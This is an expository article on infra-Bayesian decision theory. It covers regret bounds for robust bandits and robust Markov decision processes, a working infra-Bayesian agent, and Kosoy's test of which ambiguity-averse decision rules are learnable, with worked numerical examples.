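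In the actual algorithm, arms and outcomes are points in a space with several dimensions. The region is an ellipsoid in a space that combines the two, so what the learner sees on one arm also bears on the others. Averages of n noisy outcomes are typically off by about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid may stray about that far from what the true hypothesis allows. In a block whose average falls inside the region, the learner therefore earns at least V* minus about 1/√n a round. Over T rounds, such blocks cost about T/√n. A block whose average falls outside may cost up to n, but each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. The total is on the order of

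n · log n + T/√n

Setting n to T^(2/3) roughly balances the two terms and gives regret of about T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the learner would play 100 blocks of 10,000.

Fixed blocks are wasteful, because the learner may notice long before the end that an arm is behaving unexpectedly. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm replaces the hard edge of the region with a penalty. Let p(x, y) measure how far outcome y lies from the centre of the ellipsoid, on a scale where the edge is at 1. The learner scores each arm by

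U(x) = min { r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) : all outcomes y }

and plays the arm with the highest score. This has the same form as variational preferences, with a penalty for implausible outcomes. But here the penalty reflects what the learner has not yet seen, and regret is still relative to the maxmin value.

After the learner has played the arm for m rounds in the current block, its regret in that block is, with high probability, at most about λ · m · p + m/λ, where p is the penalty term for the block's average outcome. The learner can calculate m · p after every round, and it ends the block when this reaches 1. Each block then adds about λ to the regret, plus 1/λ for each round. There are only about log T blocks, so the total is about λ · log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and the constants, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 instead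 of 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their accumulated notes.

### Which classes allow low regret

The learner needs hypotheses with some structure. Kosoy proved the first regret bounds of this kind in 2024 for an algorithm called IUCB, which keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome narrows the set. Kosoy makes four assumptions:

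- each credal set restricts only the average outcome, not the rest of the distribution;
- the restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to a constant";
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply;
- the unknown parameters of a hypothesis form a space with finitely many dimensions and enter the equations linearly.

Regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, because IUCB plays only arms that are best under some hypothesis, but it grows with the number of parameters and equations. It also grows when the equations nearly graze the edge of the outcome space, since a tiny error in the parameters can then greatly change what nature may do. Regret grows only like log T if, for example, the best arm's worst case always exceeds the best case of every inferior arm by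 a fixed margin.

Kosoy also shows that some of these dependences are unavoidable. In one family of problems with arms in D dimensions, the equations come closer to grazing the edge as T grows, and every algorithm's regret is at least on the order of T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21.

The same example shows why the second assumption asks for equations instead of inequalities. In the limit, each hypothesis states only that the average outcome lies on one side of a plane whose direction the learner does not know. Nature can then return the lowest possible reward for every arm more than 60 degrees away from a hidden direction. In a space with many dimensions, almost all arms are that far away, so most trials reveal very little. Kosoy reports running into similar trouble with hypotheses that only set a lower limit on each arm's expected reward. It therefore matters that the learner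 sees a detailed outcome, like the traffic on each road, and not just a reward. (With a small number of arms, Exp3 avoids the problem.)

Appel and Kosoy look for a general criterion for when a class of hypotheses is learnable, meaning that some algorithm has regret of order T^p for some p below 1. This is stricter than requiring average regret to vanish. Their criterion uses a "decision-estimation coefficient", which measures how badly an agent can do without being able to tell from its data. The definition starts with a prediction of what each action will bring and a small tolerance ε. The agent chooses a distribution over actions. An opponent then looks for a hypothesis that conflicts with the agent's data by no more than ε, but under which the agent falls far short of the worst-case value. The coefficient is the shortfall when the agent chooses as well as it can and the prediction is the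 least favourable one.

A broad hypothesis, which gives nature a lot of freedom, allows the behavior that a narrow one predicts, but a narrow hypothesis does not allow everything a broad one does. An agent therefore cannot rule out a broad hypothesis by seeing regular behavior, just as the learner with half its draws black could not rule out either color.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds do not match. The table shows the bounds for three rates, ignoring estimation error and logarithmic factors.

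| Coefficient proportional to | Regret that an algorithm can achieve | Regret that no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the theorem gives no bound |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Estimation is harder than in ordinary bandits, because a prediction can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The arm always gives 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, yet the agent overestimates the arm forever. Appel and Kosoy solve this with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions fall outside what that hypothesis allows, and an extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overstates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that total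 wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit indefinitely and both kinds of error stay small.

For linear problems like Kosoy's, this method also gives regret of order √T, and the bound grows linearly with the number of parameters instead of quadratically.

### What a computer can do in reasonable time

A regret bound is of little practical use if the algorithm takes too long to choose each arm. Neither Kosoy's 2024 thesis nor Appel and Kosoy's general method bounds the running time. Kosoy and Pathak do so for a special case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. The set of solutions to these equations must also avoid being tangent to the outcome ball, by a margin that the learner knows. Their second algorithm then has regret of about √T, and its running time is polynomial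 in T and in the size of the problem's description.

Choosing an arm is the hard step because the learner has to maximize a quantity that is itself a minimum. For a fixed arm, finding that minimum is a convex problem, so the algorithm can rewrite it as a maximization. The two maximizations then merge into one, which a known method can solve to any desired accuracy.

No learner can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak's problem includes ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a fixed linear function of its position, and every algorithm has regret of order √T on the worst of these. So in this class, permanent ambiguity does not worsen the rate at which an agent can approach its target.

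Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists unless P = NP:

| Change to the tractable case | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| Arms form a general polytope instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| Equations also multiply in the arm (trilinear instead of bilinear) | NP-hard |
| Arms form a simplex instead of a ball | tractable, using Exp3 on the corners |

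The first change is the most troubling, because a simplex is the natural shape whenever there are finitely many possible outcomes and the agent is unsure of their probabilities. In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that has been told the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak add an example in which such an agent can plan easily but learning is still intractable, so a fast planner would not be enough.

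These results concern the worst instances of each problem, and approximations may work well on typical ones. They also do not show that maxmin is harder to compute than other attitudes, because the paper analyzes no other rule.

### Problems with several states

A robust Markov decision process adds states to a robust bandit, and each action in each state has a credal set over rewards and next states. Most of the theory divides time into episodes of H steps. Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round of a bandit, where the arm is the agent's policy for the episode and the outcome is everything that happens during it.

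With S states, A actions and K episodes, the newer result gives regret of about H · √(S³AK), up to logarithmic factors. When K is large, this improves on the bound of Tian and colleagues, which is about H² · (SAK²)^(1/3). Part of the difference arises because the newer result also assumes that the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. If we remove a factor of H from the older bound to allow for this, the newer bound is smaller once K exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for a problem with ten states and two actions. This comparison ignores constants, which could make the figure much higher or lower.

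Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √K regret. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, reach that rate against a more demanding target, but not in polynomial time. The target, introduced by Ratliff and colleagues (2026) in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, takes the worst case only over the ways the opponent actually behaved in each state during the run. It equals the best response in hindsight if the opponent never changes its policy, and falls to the ordinary worst-case value if the opponent behaves in every way it can. Ratliff and colleagues' algorithm had regret of about √K against a fixed opponent but K^(2/3) in general.

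The older methods fall short of √K because their estimates lag behind the opponent's changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a state has a loss of 0 for most of the run and then a loss of 1 in each of the last K^(2/3) episodes. With a million episodes, the true total loss over the last 10,000 is 10,000, but a learner that relies on the running average would estimate it at about 50. A learner that forgets old data faster reacts sooner but has to keep relearning what has not changed. Liu and colleagues avoid this trade-off by weighing complete tables of predicted values against each other, but there may be up to (HK + 1)^S such tables. For ten states, five steps and 1,000 episodes, this is about 10^37.

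Liu and colleagues assume a different order of play from Appel and Kosoy, so their result does not simply replace the earlier one. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide which of two colours to bet on in Ellsberg's unknown urn. If nature has to fix the urn's contents before the toss, the agent wins half the time. If nature can wait until it sees the chosen colour, it can make the agent lose every time. Appel and Kosoy let nature respond to each action and therefore set a lower target for the learner, while Liu and colleagues have both sides move at once and set a higher one.

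| Result | Problem | Regret, up to logarithmic factors | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2024) | linear robust bandits | √T | no guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | linear robust bandits | √T | no |
| Kosoy and Pathak | linear robust bandits on balls | √T | yes |
| Tian and colleagues | episodic games | K^(2/3) | yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | episodic robust decision processes | √K | no |
| Liu and colleagues | episodic games, stricter target | √K | no |

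### Ruling out traps

Dividing the task into episodes keeps the agent from getting permanently trapped, because a new episode begins after H steps whatever the agent does. A single mistake can therefore lose at most one episode's reward. In the setup of Tian and colleagues, nature chooses each starting state and could choose a bad one in response to the agent's past behavior. This adds no regret, because the target for each episode is the value of its starting state, so a bad start lowers the target too.

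Without episodes, the agent must be able to recover on its own. Tian and colleagues mention earlier results on learning in games that hold only for "communicating" games, where a player can get from any state to any other. Under ambiguity, the agent must be able to do this however nature behaves. Suppose a bridge connects two islands, and a precise hypothesis says that it is open on half of all days. An agent that crosses by mistake can return within a few days. If an imprecise hypothesis instead allows nature to open and close the bridge in any pattern, the agent may never get back.

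With a worst-case target, some disasters count as regret and others don't. Suppose we change the earlier heaven-and-hell problem so that under the first hypothesis left leads to heaven and nature decides where right leads, while under the second the directions are swapped. An agent that knows which hypothesis is true can guarantee itself heaven, so one that doesn't know can have as much regret as before. If nature instead decides where both directions lead, even the informed agent can't guarantee heaven, so regret is zero even if the agent ends up in hell.

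The target can also hide lasting harm in a robust bandit. Suppose nature can make either of two levers pay anything from 0.4 to 0.9 on average. In fact, both pay 0.9 until the agent first pulls the right-hand lever, and 0.4 forever after. An agent that tries each lever once ends up with 0.4 a round. It has no regret, because no informed agent could have guaranteed more. Yet if it had never pulled the right-hand lever, it would have gone on earning 0.9. Low regret therefore shows that the agent secured what its hypotheses guarantee, but experimenting may still have permanently lowered its earnings.

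### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Almost all work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems with no changing state. The agent represents its belief as a finite list of evaluators, each consisting of a weighted probability distribution and an offset, a number added to the expected payoff. It values a policy by the lowest figure any evaluator gives.

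The offset solves the planning problem from the previous section. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps what its plan would have earned in them by adding it to the offset. In the earlier example, the agent knew only that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. After seeing X = 0, it dropped its plan to predict 1 and tossed a coin instead. The table shows how offsets change this for the two extreme distributions in the set. Each entry is the sum of the offset and the payoff still at stake.

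| Distribution | Predict 1 | Predict 0 | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always equals Y | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6 |
| X is always the opposite of Y | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |
| Lowest value | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Predicting 1 has the highest worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan without having to commit to it in advance.

Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single evaluator and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits. Its choices matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly, as they should when there is no ambiguity.

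In a second test, nature chose the arms' chances of paying out anew each round, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees 0.4. The comparison agents were Bayesians, each certain that both chances were fixed at particular ends of their ranges, and some of them pulled the first arm. Compared with pulling whichever arm is actually better, the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 a round and such a Bayesian up to 0.5. But the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. It describes staying with that arm as correct even if the first one keeps paying more, since nature could be drawing the agent to the first arm in order to lower its chance later. This claim is too strong for a long run, where Exp3 with two arms would also secure about 0.4 a round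 and would take advantage of the first arm for as long as it stayed better.

The third test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box as well. Here the closed box held $10 or nothing, and the open one held $1. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the closed box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 11 − 10q, so the agent should take only the closed box when q is above 0.55, and it did. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

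Only the last test involved learning under ambiguity. One of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the more frequent reward also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The paper calls this arm a trap, but the agent can stop pulling it at any time, so it isn't a trap in the sense used so far. The regret figures imply that the chance of disaster was 1 percent per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The expected reward from each pull of the dangerous arm is then 9.6 lower than from the other arm.

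The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents did, and each either chose the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's prior for risky | Runs with a disaster | Median regret | 95th percentile |
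|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

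The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian (one that looks only one round ahead) with the right prior. A greedy Bayesian pulls the dangerous arm if it puts the chance of a risky world below 4 percent, because it then expects to gain more than it loses. With a prior of 1 percent, it therefore pulls the arm even when 99 percent of worlds are risky.

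In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6. It lost 0.4 in each of 99 rounds by pulling the worse arm, and pulled the better arm only once. Its beliefs include certainty that the world is risky, which no evidence can remove. The earlier maxmin agent never ran a trial for the same reason. A longer run would not help, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret remains linear.

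But each world in this test is a precise hypothesis, and data could eventually show which one is true. The learners for robust bandits would be optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what a hypothesis leaves open. Such a learner would pull the better-paying arm until the first disaster. In a risky world, this takes 100 pulls on average and loses about 960. Over a million rounds, that is about 0.001 a round, while the cautious agent loses 0.4 a round forever in a safe world. In a run of only 100 rounds, however, the optimistic learner would do as badly as the Bayesians with the wrong prior.

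The agent also compares policies from a fixed list and handles only small sets of hypotheses. No action in the tests affects which options are available later, so the tests cannot show how the agent would cope with real traps. None of the tests requires the agent to learn which of several imprecise hypotheses is true while nature varies the outcomes within that hypothesis, the problem that the regret bounds for robust bandits address.

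## Testing whether a decision rule is learnable

The regret bounds for robust bandits all assume a maxmin agent. An agent with another attitude toward ambiguity needs its own target, which we can define in the same way, as the value its decision rule would assign to the best policy if the agent knew the true hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy turned this idea into a general test of decision rules.

### Kosoy's test

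Suppose an agent follows policy π and hypothesis h is true. Each way nature might behave leads to a long-run mix of outcomes, such as one in which arm 2 pays out in 30 percent of rounds. Because h doesn't fully determine nature's behavior, it allows a credal set of these mixes, F(h, π). Earlier rounds have more weight in each mix, and how much more depends on the agent's patience, γ, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, the first round has 1 percent of the weight and the first 100 rounds together have about 63 percent. The closer γ is to 1, the more evenly the weight is spread. Kosoy's full definition counts short sequences of actions and observations instead of single outcomes, so that payoffs can depend on what happens over several rounds.

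A decision rule D turns each credal set of this kind into one number. The agent's regret under h is then

Regret(h, π) = max { D(F(h, π′)) : all policies π′ } − D(F(h, π))

A class of hypotheses is learnable under D if the agent can ensure that this regret goes to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. Under maxmin, D is the lowest average payoff in the set, so the first term is the worst-case value. Minimax regret doesn't fit this form because the value it gives a policy depends on which other policies are available.

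Kosoy considers only rules that are continuous, so that a tiny change in the credal set never causes a jump in value. The main class in question consists of communicating problems with finitely many states, where the agent can undo any move. Kosoy makes these claims:

| Decision rule | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Lowest average payoff (maxmin) | yes |
| Alpha-maxmin (Hurwicz), for any α | yes |
| Any rule whose value never falls when the credal set grows | seems so |
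| Lowest average of one payoff plus lowest average of another | not in general |
| Lowest average payoff plus a rule whose value never falls when the set grows | not in general |

The highest average payoff is a rule of the third kind, because a larger set can never lower it. The Hurwicz rule adds a worst case and a best case, so it belongs in the last row. It avoids the general failure because both parts refer to the same payoff.

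Kosoy then asks whether any rules are learnable besides Hurwicz (which includes maxmin) and those whose value never falls as the set grows. If so, infra-Bayesian theory could be extended to them. If not, maxmin would gain a new kind of justification, since the axioms economists use to derive decision rules do not involve learnability.

The question appears to still be open. Appel and Kosoy prove their regret bounds only for maxmin, as do Kosoy and Pathak. In 2025 Kosoy announced a paper on ambiguous online learning, but did not announce an answer to this question.

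Kosoy stated these claims without proofs. A family of small bandit problems shows why they are plausible. The examples and arguments below do not come from published sources, but each takes only a little arithmetic to check.

In all of the examples, arm 1 always gives outcome x, and arm 2 gives either y or z. There are three hypotheses:

- under Y, arm 2 always gives y;
- under Z, arm 2 always gives z;
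- under U, nature chooses between y and z in every round.

If nature always chooses y under U, the agent sees exactly what it would see under Y. So whatever it does after a long run of y must be good enough under both hypotheses.

### Adding two worst cases

Suppose each outcome gives two payoffs, and the agent values a policy by the lowest average of the first payoff plus the lowest average of the second. The payoffs are (1/4, 1/4) for x, (0, 1) for y and (1, 0) for z.

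| Policy | Value under Y | Value under Z | Value under U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always arm 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Arm 2 is worth 0 under U because nature could always give y, which makes the first average 0, or always give z, which makes the second average 0. The agent adds the two worst cases even though they cannot both happen.

A learner has to stay on arm 2 after a long run of y to avoid regret under Y, and after a long run of z to avoid regret under Z. But a policy that does both is worth almost nothing under U, where arm 1 guarantees 1/2.

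Even if the learner splits its time between the arms, its regret is at least 1/4 under at least one of Y, Z and U, however patient it is. Let a be the share of rounds it spends on arm 1 when arm 2 always gives y, and b the share when arm 2 always gives z. Its regret is a/2 under Y and b/2 under Z. Under U, the lowest first average is at most a/4 and the lowest second average is at most b/4, so its regret is at least 1/2 − (a + b)/4. The regret under Y plus the regret under Z plus twice the regret under U is therefore at least 1, so at least one of the three regrets is 1/4 or more. An agent that chooses its arm by a fair coin toss in each round has a regret of exactly 1/4 under all three.

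This resembles the pair of bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn. Each bet had a low value under maxmin, although the two together paid $100 for certain. Here, the two payoffs from arm 2 always add up to 1, and the two from arm 1 add up to 1/2. A maxmin agent that received the sum of the two payoffs would always pull arm 2 and would have nothing to learn.

Research on games with several payoffs usually avoids the problem by looking at one run at a time. *Approachability in unknown games* (2014) studies a player who receives a vector of payoffs in each round, does not know how the game works, and wants its average payoff vector to approach a target set. If the target is the set of pairs that sum to at least 1, always pulling arm 2 keeps the average inside it whatever nature does. The sum of two worst cases, by contrast, combines averages from two different runs.

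An agent might end up with such a rule if it were unsure what its payoff was. Suppose a coin toss before the first round decides which of the two payoffs counts, and nature sees the result but the agent never does. On average over the coin toss, the agent can guarantee a payoff of half the sum of the two worst cases. Kosoy notes that hidden variables of this kind cause problems for learnability. In ordinary robust bandits, the agent can calculate its reward from the outcome it sees. Kosoy and Pathak contrast this with "partial monitoring", where the agent sees a signal that may not reveal its reward.

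A maxmin learner can ignore options that nature never uses, but those options matter to an agent that adds two worst cases. If arm 2 has given only y, the second agent's value under U still depends on how well it would have done if arm 2 had given only z.

### Adding a worst case and a best case

Now suppose the agent adds the lowest average of the first payoff to the highest average of the second. The payoff pairs are (1/2, 0) for x, (0, 1) for y and (1/2, 1) for z. The table ignores the effect of a single round, which disappears as the agent becomes more patient.

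| Policy | Value under Y | Value under Z | Value under U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always arm 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Arm 2 until it first gives y, then arm 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

Under U, the third policy is the best possible. If nature always gives z, the agent stays on arm 2 and the second payoff averages 1. If nature ever gives y, the agent moves to arm 1 and the first payoff averages about 1/2. So the lowest average of the first payoff is about 1/2, and the highest average of the second is 1.

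Under Y, however, the agent should stay on arm 2. The best arm after a long run of y therefore depends on which hypothesis is true, and the agent cannot tell this from the run. Settling on arm 1 gives it a regret near 1/2 under Y, and settling on arm 2 gives it a regret near 1/2 under U. If it spends a share a of its time on arm 1 after such a run, its regret is a/2 under Y and at least about (1 − a)/2 under U. These add up to at least about 1/2, so the best it can do is a regret of about 1/4 under each.

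The conflict arises from how the agent counts the second payoff. Under U, nature might have given z every time, and this possibility is enough to secure a high second average. The agent can then use the run of y to protect the first payoff. Under Y, nature cannot give z, so the agent can get the second payoff only by accepting y.

### Why rules that favour larger sets pass

If a rule's value never falls when the credal set grows, the agent can act as if nature were trying to help it. Under U, a helpful nature can reveal that the hypothesis is U by doing something that Y and Z rule out.

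Suppose the agent values an arm by adding the highest average of the first payoff to the highest average of the second. The payoffs are (0.7, 0.7) for x, (0, 1) for y and (1, 0) for z. Arm 1 is worth 1.4 under every hypothesis. Arm 2 is worth 1 under Y or Z but 2 under U, where nature could make either average as high as 1.

The agent can pull arm 2 twice, stay there if it sees both y and z, and otherwise move to arm 1. Under Y or Z, it always moves and gets almost 1.4. Under U, nature could give y, then z, then y forever, which brings the second average close to 1, or y, then z, then z forever, which brings the first average close to 1. The policy is therefore worth almost 2. Apart from the first two rounds, nature can produce every mix of outcomes that it could produce if the agent had known U from the start. Any continuous rule that favours larger sets of mixes will therefore value this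 policy almost as highly as the informed agent's.

Passing the test in this way means little, and Kosoy does not find these rules very interesting. Suppose the only payoff function gives 0.6 for x, 0 for y and 1 for z, and the agent values a policy by its best case. Under U, the agent could pull arm 2 for a million rounds and earn nothing, while arm 1 would have earned it 0.6 every time. Its regret would still be zero, because nature could have made arm 2 yield a payoff.

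### Why Hurwicz passes

With the same single payoff, a Hurwicz agent with α = 1/2 gives equal weight to the lowest and highest averages. The values are as follows, again ignoring the effect of a single round:

| Policy | Value under Y | Value under Z | Value under U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always arm 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 until it first gives y, then arm 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

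The third policy is the best possible under all three hypotheses, so the agent doesn't need to know which is true. Under U, its worst case is about 0.6, because the agent leaves arm 2 the first time it gives no reward. Its best case is 1, because the agent stays on arm 2 if it always gives a reward. Responding to what nature does therefore helps even an agent that knows the hypothesis.

An agent that applied the Hurwicz rule separately in each round would miss this. It would value arm 1 at 0.6 and arm 2 at 0.5, so it would pull arm 1 every time under U. In Kosoy's test, the agent applies the rule once, to the whole policy.

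The example works because leaving a bad arm improves the worst case without reducing the best case. When arm 2 stops giving rewards, the agent gains by moving to arm 1 under either hypothesis, Y or U. In the earlier example with two payoffs, a run of y was bad for one payoff and good for the other.

We can extend this to any finite class of bandit hypotheses. Suppose there is one payoff, between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis h gives each arm a range of expected payoffs. Let V be the highest of the arms' lower limits and W the highest of their upper limits. No policy can have a worst case above V, since every arm could be at its lower limit, and no policy can have a best case above W.

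The learner makes two claims for each hypothesis. One is that the arm with the best lower limit pays at least V on average, and the other is that the arm with the best upper limit pays at least W. It then does the following:

1. It sorts the claims for all hypotheses from the highest promised payoff to the lowest.
2. It pulls the arm named in the first claim for as long as that arm keeps the promise, allowing for bad luck.
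3. When the arm's total falls too far short, the learner drops the claim for good and moves to the next one.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, G and B:

| Hypothesis | Arm 1 can pay | Arm 2 can pay | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The learner tests four claims in order: arm 1 pays at least 0.9, arm 2 pays at least 0.8, arm 2 pays at least 0.5, and arm 1 pays at least 0.2. If G is true, and nature makes arm 1 pay 0.7 and arm 2 pay 0.55, the learner drops the first two claims and stays with arm 2, where it earns more than the 0.5 it could have guaranteed if it had known G. If B is true and both arms pay 0.3, it drops the first three claims and stays with arm 1, where it earns more than the guaranteed 0.2.

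The learner has to allow for chance without losing too much. Over T rounds, it can drop a claim when the arm's total falls more than √(T · ln T) below the claimed amount. A standard inequality for sums of random payoffs shows that the probability of dropping a true claim is at most 1/T. The learner loses at most √(T · ln T) plus one round's payoff on each claim it drops. With a million rounds, the allowance is about 3,700 units, so the learner loses at most about 15,000 units on four claims, or 0.015 a round. This average loss falls to zero as T grows.

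If nature keeps a claim throughout the run, the learner almost certainly never drops it, and so never moves on to a claim with a lower promised payoff. The learner's average payoff is therefore at least the promised amount minus the average loss from testing, which goes to zero. If h is true, nature must keep the claim about V, so the learner's worst case is close to V. Nature may also keep the claim about W, so the learner's best case is close to W. The same policy achieves both results whichever hypothesis is true.

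The class can even be infinite if we can list its hypotheses one after another. The learner can include more of the list in longer runs, for instance the first T^(1/4) hypotheses in a run of T rounds. The regret per round still vanishes, and every hypothesis is included once the run is long enough.

This argument extends from the Hurwicz rule to any continuous rule that depends only on the worst and best averages and never falls when either one rises. One example is the square root of the product of the worst and best averages. The informed agent can do no better than V and W, and the learner comes close to both, so the learner's value comes close to the informed agent's.

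That rule is neither a Hurwicz rule nor one that favours larger sets. It ranks a range from 0.3 to 0.6 above a range from 0.1 to 1, which a Hurwicz rule does only if α is above 2/3. It also ranks a range from 0.5 to 1 above a range from 0.68 to 0.7, which a Hurwicz rule does only if α is below 0.625. Finally, it ranks a certain 0.5 above a range from 0 to 1, so enlarging a set can lower the set's value. The answer to Kosoy's question is therefore yes for bandits of this kind.

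The new rules do have a drawback, because they depend on how we measure payoffs. Suppose we want a rule whose value rises by c when every payoff rises by c, and doubles when every payoff doubles. If such a rule depends only on the worst average a and the best average b, we can subtract a from both and then divide by b − a, which gives

g(a, b) = a + (b − a) · g(0, 1)

This is the Hurwicz rule with α = 1 − g(0, 1). Hurwicz rules are therefore the only rules of this type that do not depend on the zero point or unit of payoff.

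### Problems with several states

Kosoy asks about problems with changing states, which the argument for bandits does not cover. In a bandit, testing a claim does not change the arms, so a learner that drops the claim can still pull any of them. With several states, a test may lead the agent into a trap, as in the heaven-and-hell environments.

When hypotheses are imprecise, whether an action is a trap can depend on the decision rule. Suppose an agent starts in a room where nature sets each round's payoff anywhere from 0 to 1. Every round, the agent must press one of two buttons. One moves it permanently to a second room, where every payoff is 0.5, and the other does nothing. The agent does not know which is which.

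A maxmin agent wants to reach the second room, because the first room guarantees nothing. It presses one button and then the other, and reaches the second room within two rounds. Its regret vanishes under both hypotheses.

A Hurwicz agent that knew the buttons would stay in the first room while nature gave a reward of 1 and leave as soon as nature gave less. Its worst case would be about 0.5 and its best case 1, for a value of about 1 − α/2. An agent that doesn't know the buttons has at least an even chance of moving to the second room at once under one of the hypotheses, however it chooses its first button. Its best case in that room is 0.5, so its overall best case under that hypothesis is at most 0.75. Its regret is then at least about (1 − α)/4, or 0.125 when α is 1/2. The pair of hypotheses is learnable under maxmin but not under Hurwicz with any α below 1.

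Conversely, a maxmin agent can have large regret in the earlier version of heaven and hell where nature decides what lies in one of the two directions. An agent that looks only at the best case has no regret there, since either direction could lead to heaven. A Hurwicz agent with α strictly between 0 and 1 fails in both problems, because it needs to protect both its worst case and its best case.

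In a communicating problem, the agent can always go back, so neither example applies. Kosoy says weaker conditions are enough for maxmin, such as the agent always being able to force a return to its starting state. The two-room example shows that a condition designed for maxmin may be too weak for other rules.

For a finite class of communicating hypotheses, the learner might test claims about whole policies instead of arms. But a good policy may earn little while the agent moves to a better state, so the learner would need to know how long to wait before dropping a claim. It would also have to reach that state without knowing which hypothesis correctly describes how to get there. In a finite class, the expected travel time between states has a maximum under the class's own hypotheses, so extending the argument looks plausible. The class of all communicating problems has no such maximum,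 so a proof would need to let the waiting time grow with the agent's patience. Until someone works out these steps, the bandit result does not answer Kosoy's question for problems with several states.

### Variational and smooth rules

Kosoy's test gives a decision rule only a credal set, but a variational agent also needs a penalty, and a smooth agent also needs a second-order belief. Whether these rules are learnable depends on how we add the penalty or belief. No published work seems to have applied the test to either family, but the answer differs among simple cases.

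If nature incurs a bounded penalty once per run, the penalty's effect on the average payoff shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. A penalty of 10 units adds 0.1 to the average payoff over 100 rounds, but only 0.00001 over a million. In the long run, the agent therefore values policies as a maxmin agent would and can learn whatever a maxmin agent can learn.

A penalty in every round does not fade and can prevent learning. Suppose x pays 0.5, y pays 0 and z pays 1. Under hypothesis Y, arm 2 always gives y. Under hypothesis N, arm 2 normally gives z, but nature can replace z with y at a penalty of 1 each time. Arm 2 is then worth 1 under N, because each round brings either a payoff of 1 or a payoff of 0 plus a penalty of 1.

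After a long run of y, arm 1 is better under Y and arm 2 is better under N. If the agent spends a share a of its time on arm 1, its regret is (1 − a)/2 under Y and at least a/2 under N. These two amounts add up to 1/2, so regret is at least 1/4 under either Y or N. The penalty raises the agent's valuation of arm 2, but the agent never receives it as payoff and cannot tell from its observations whether the penalty applies.

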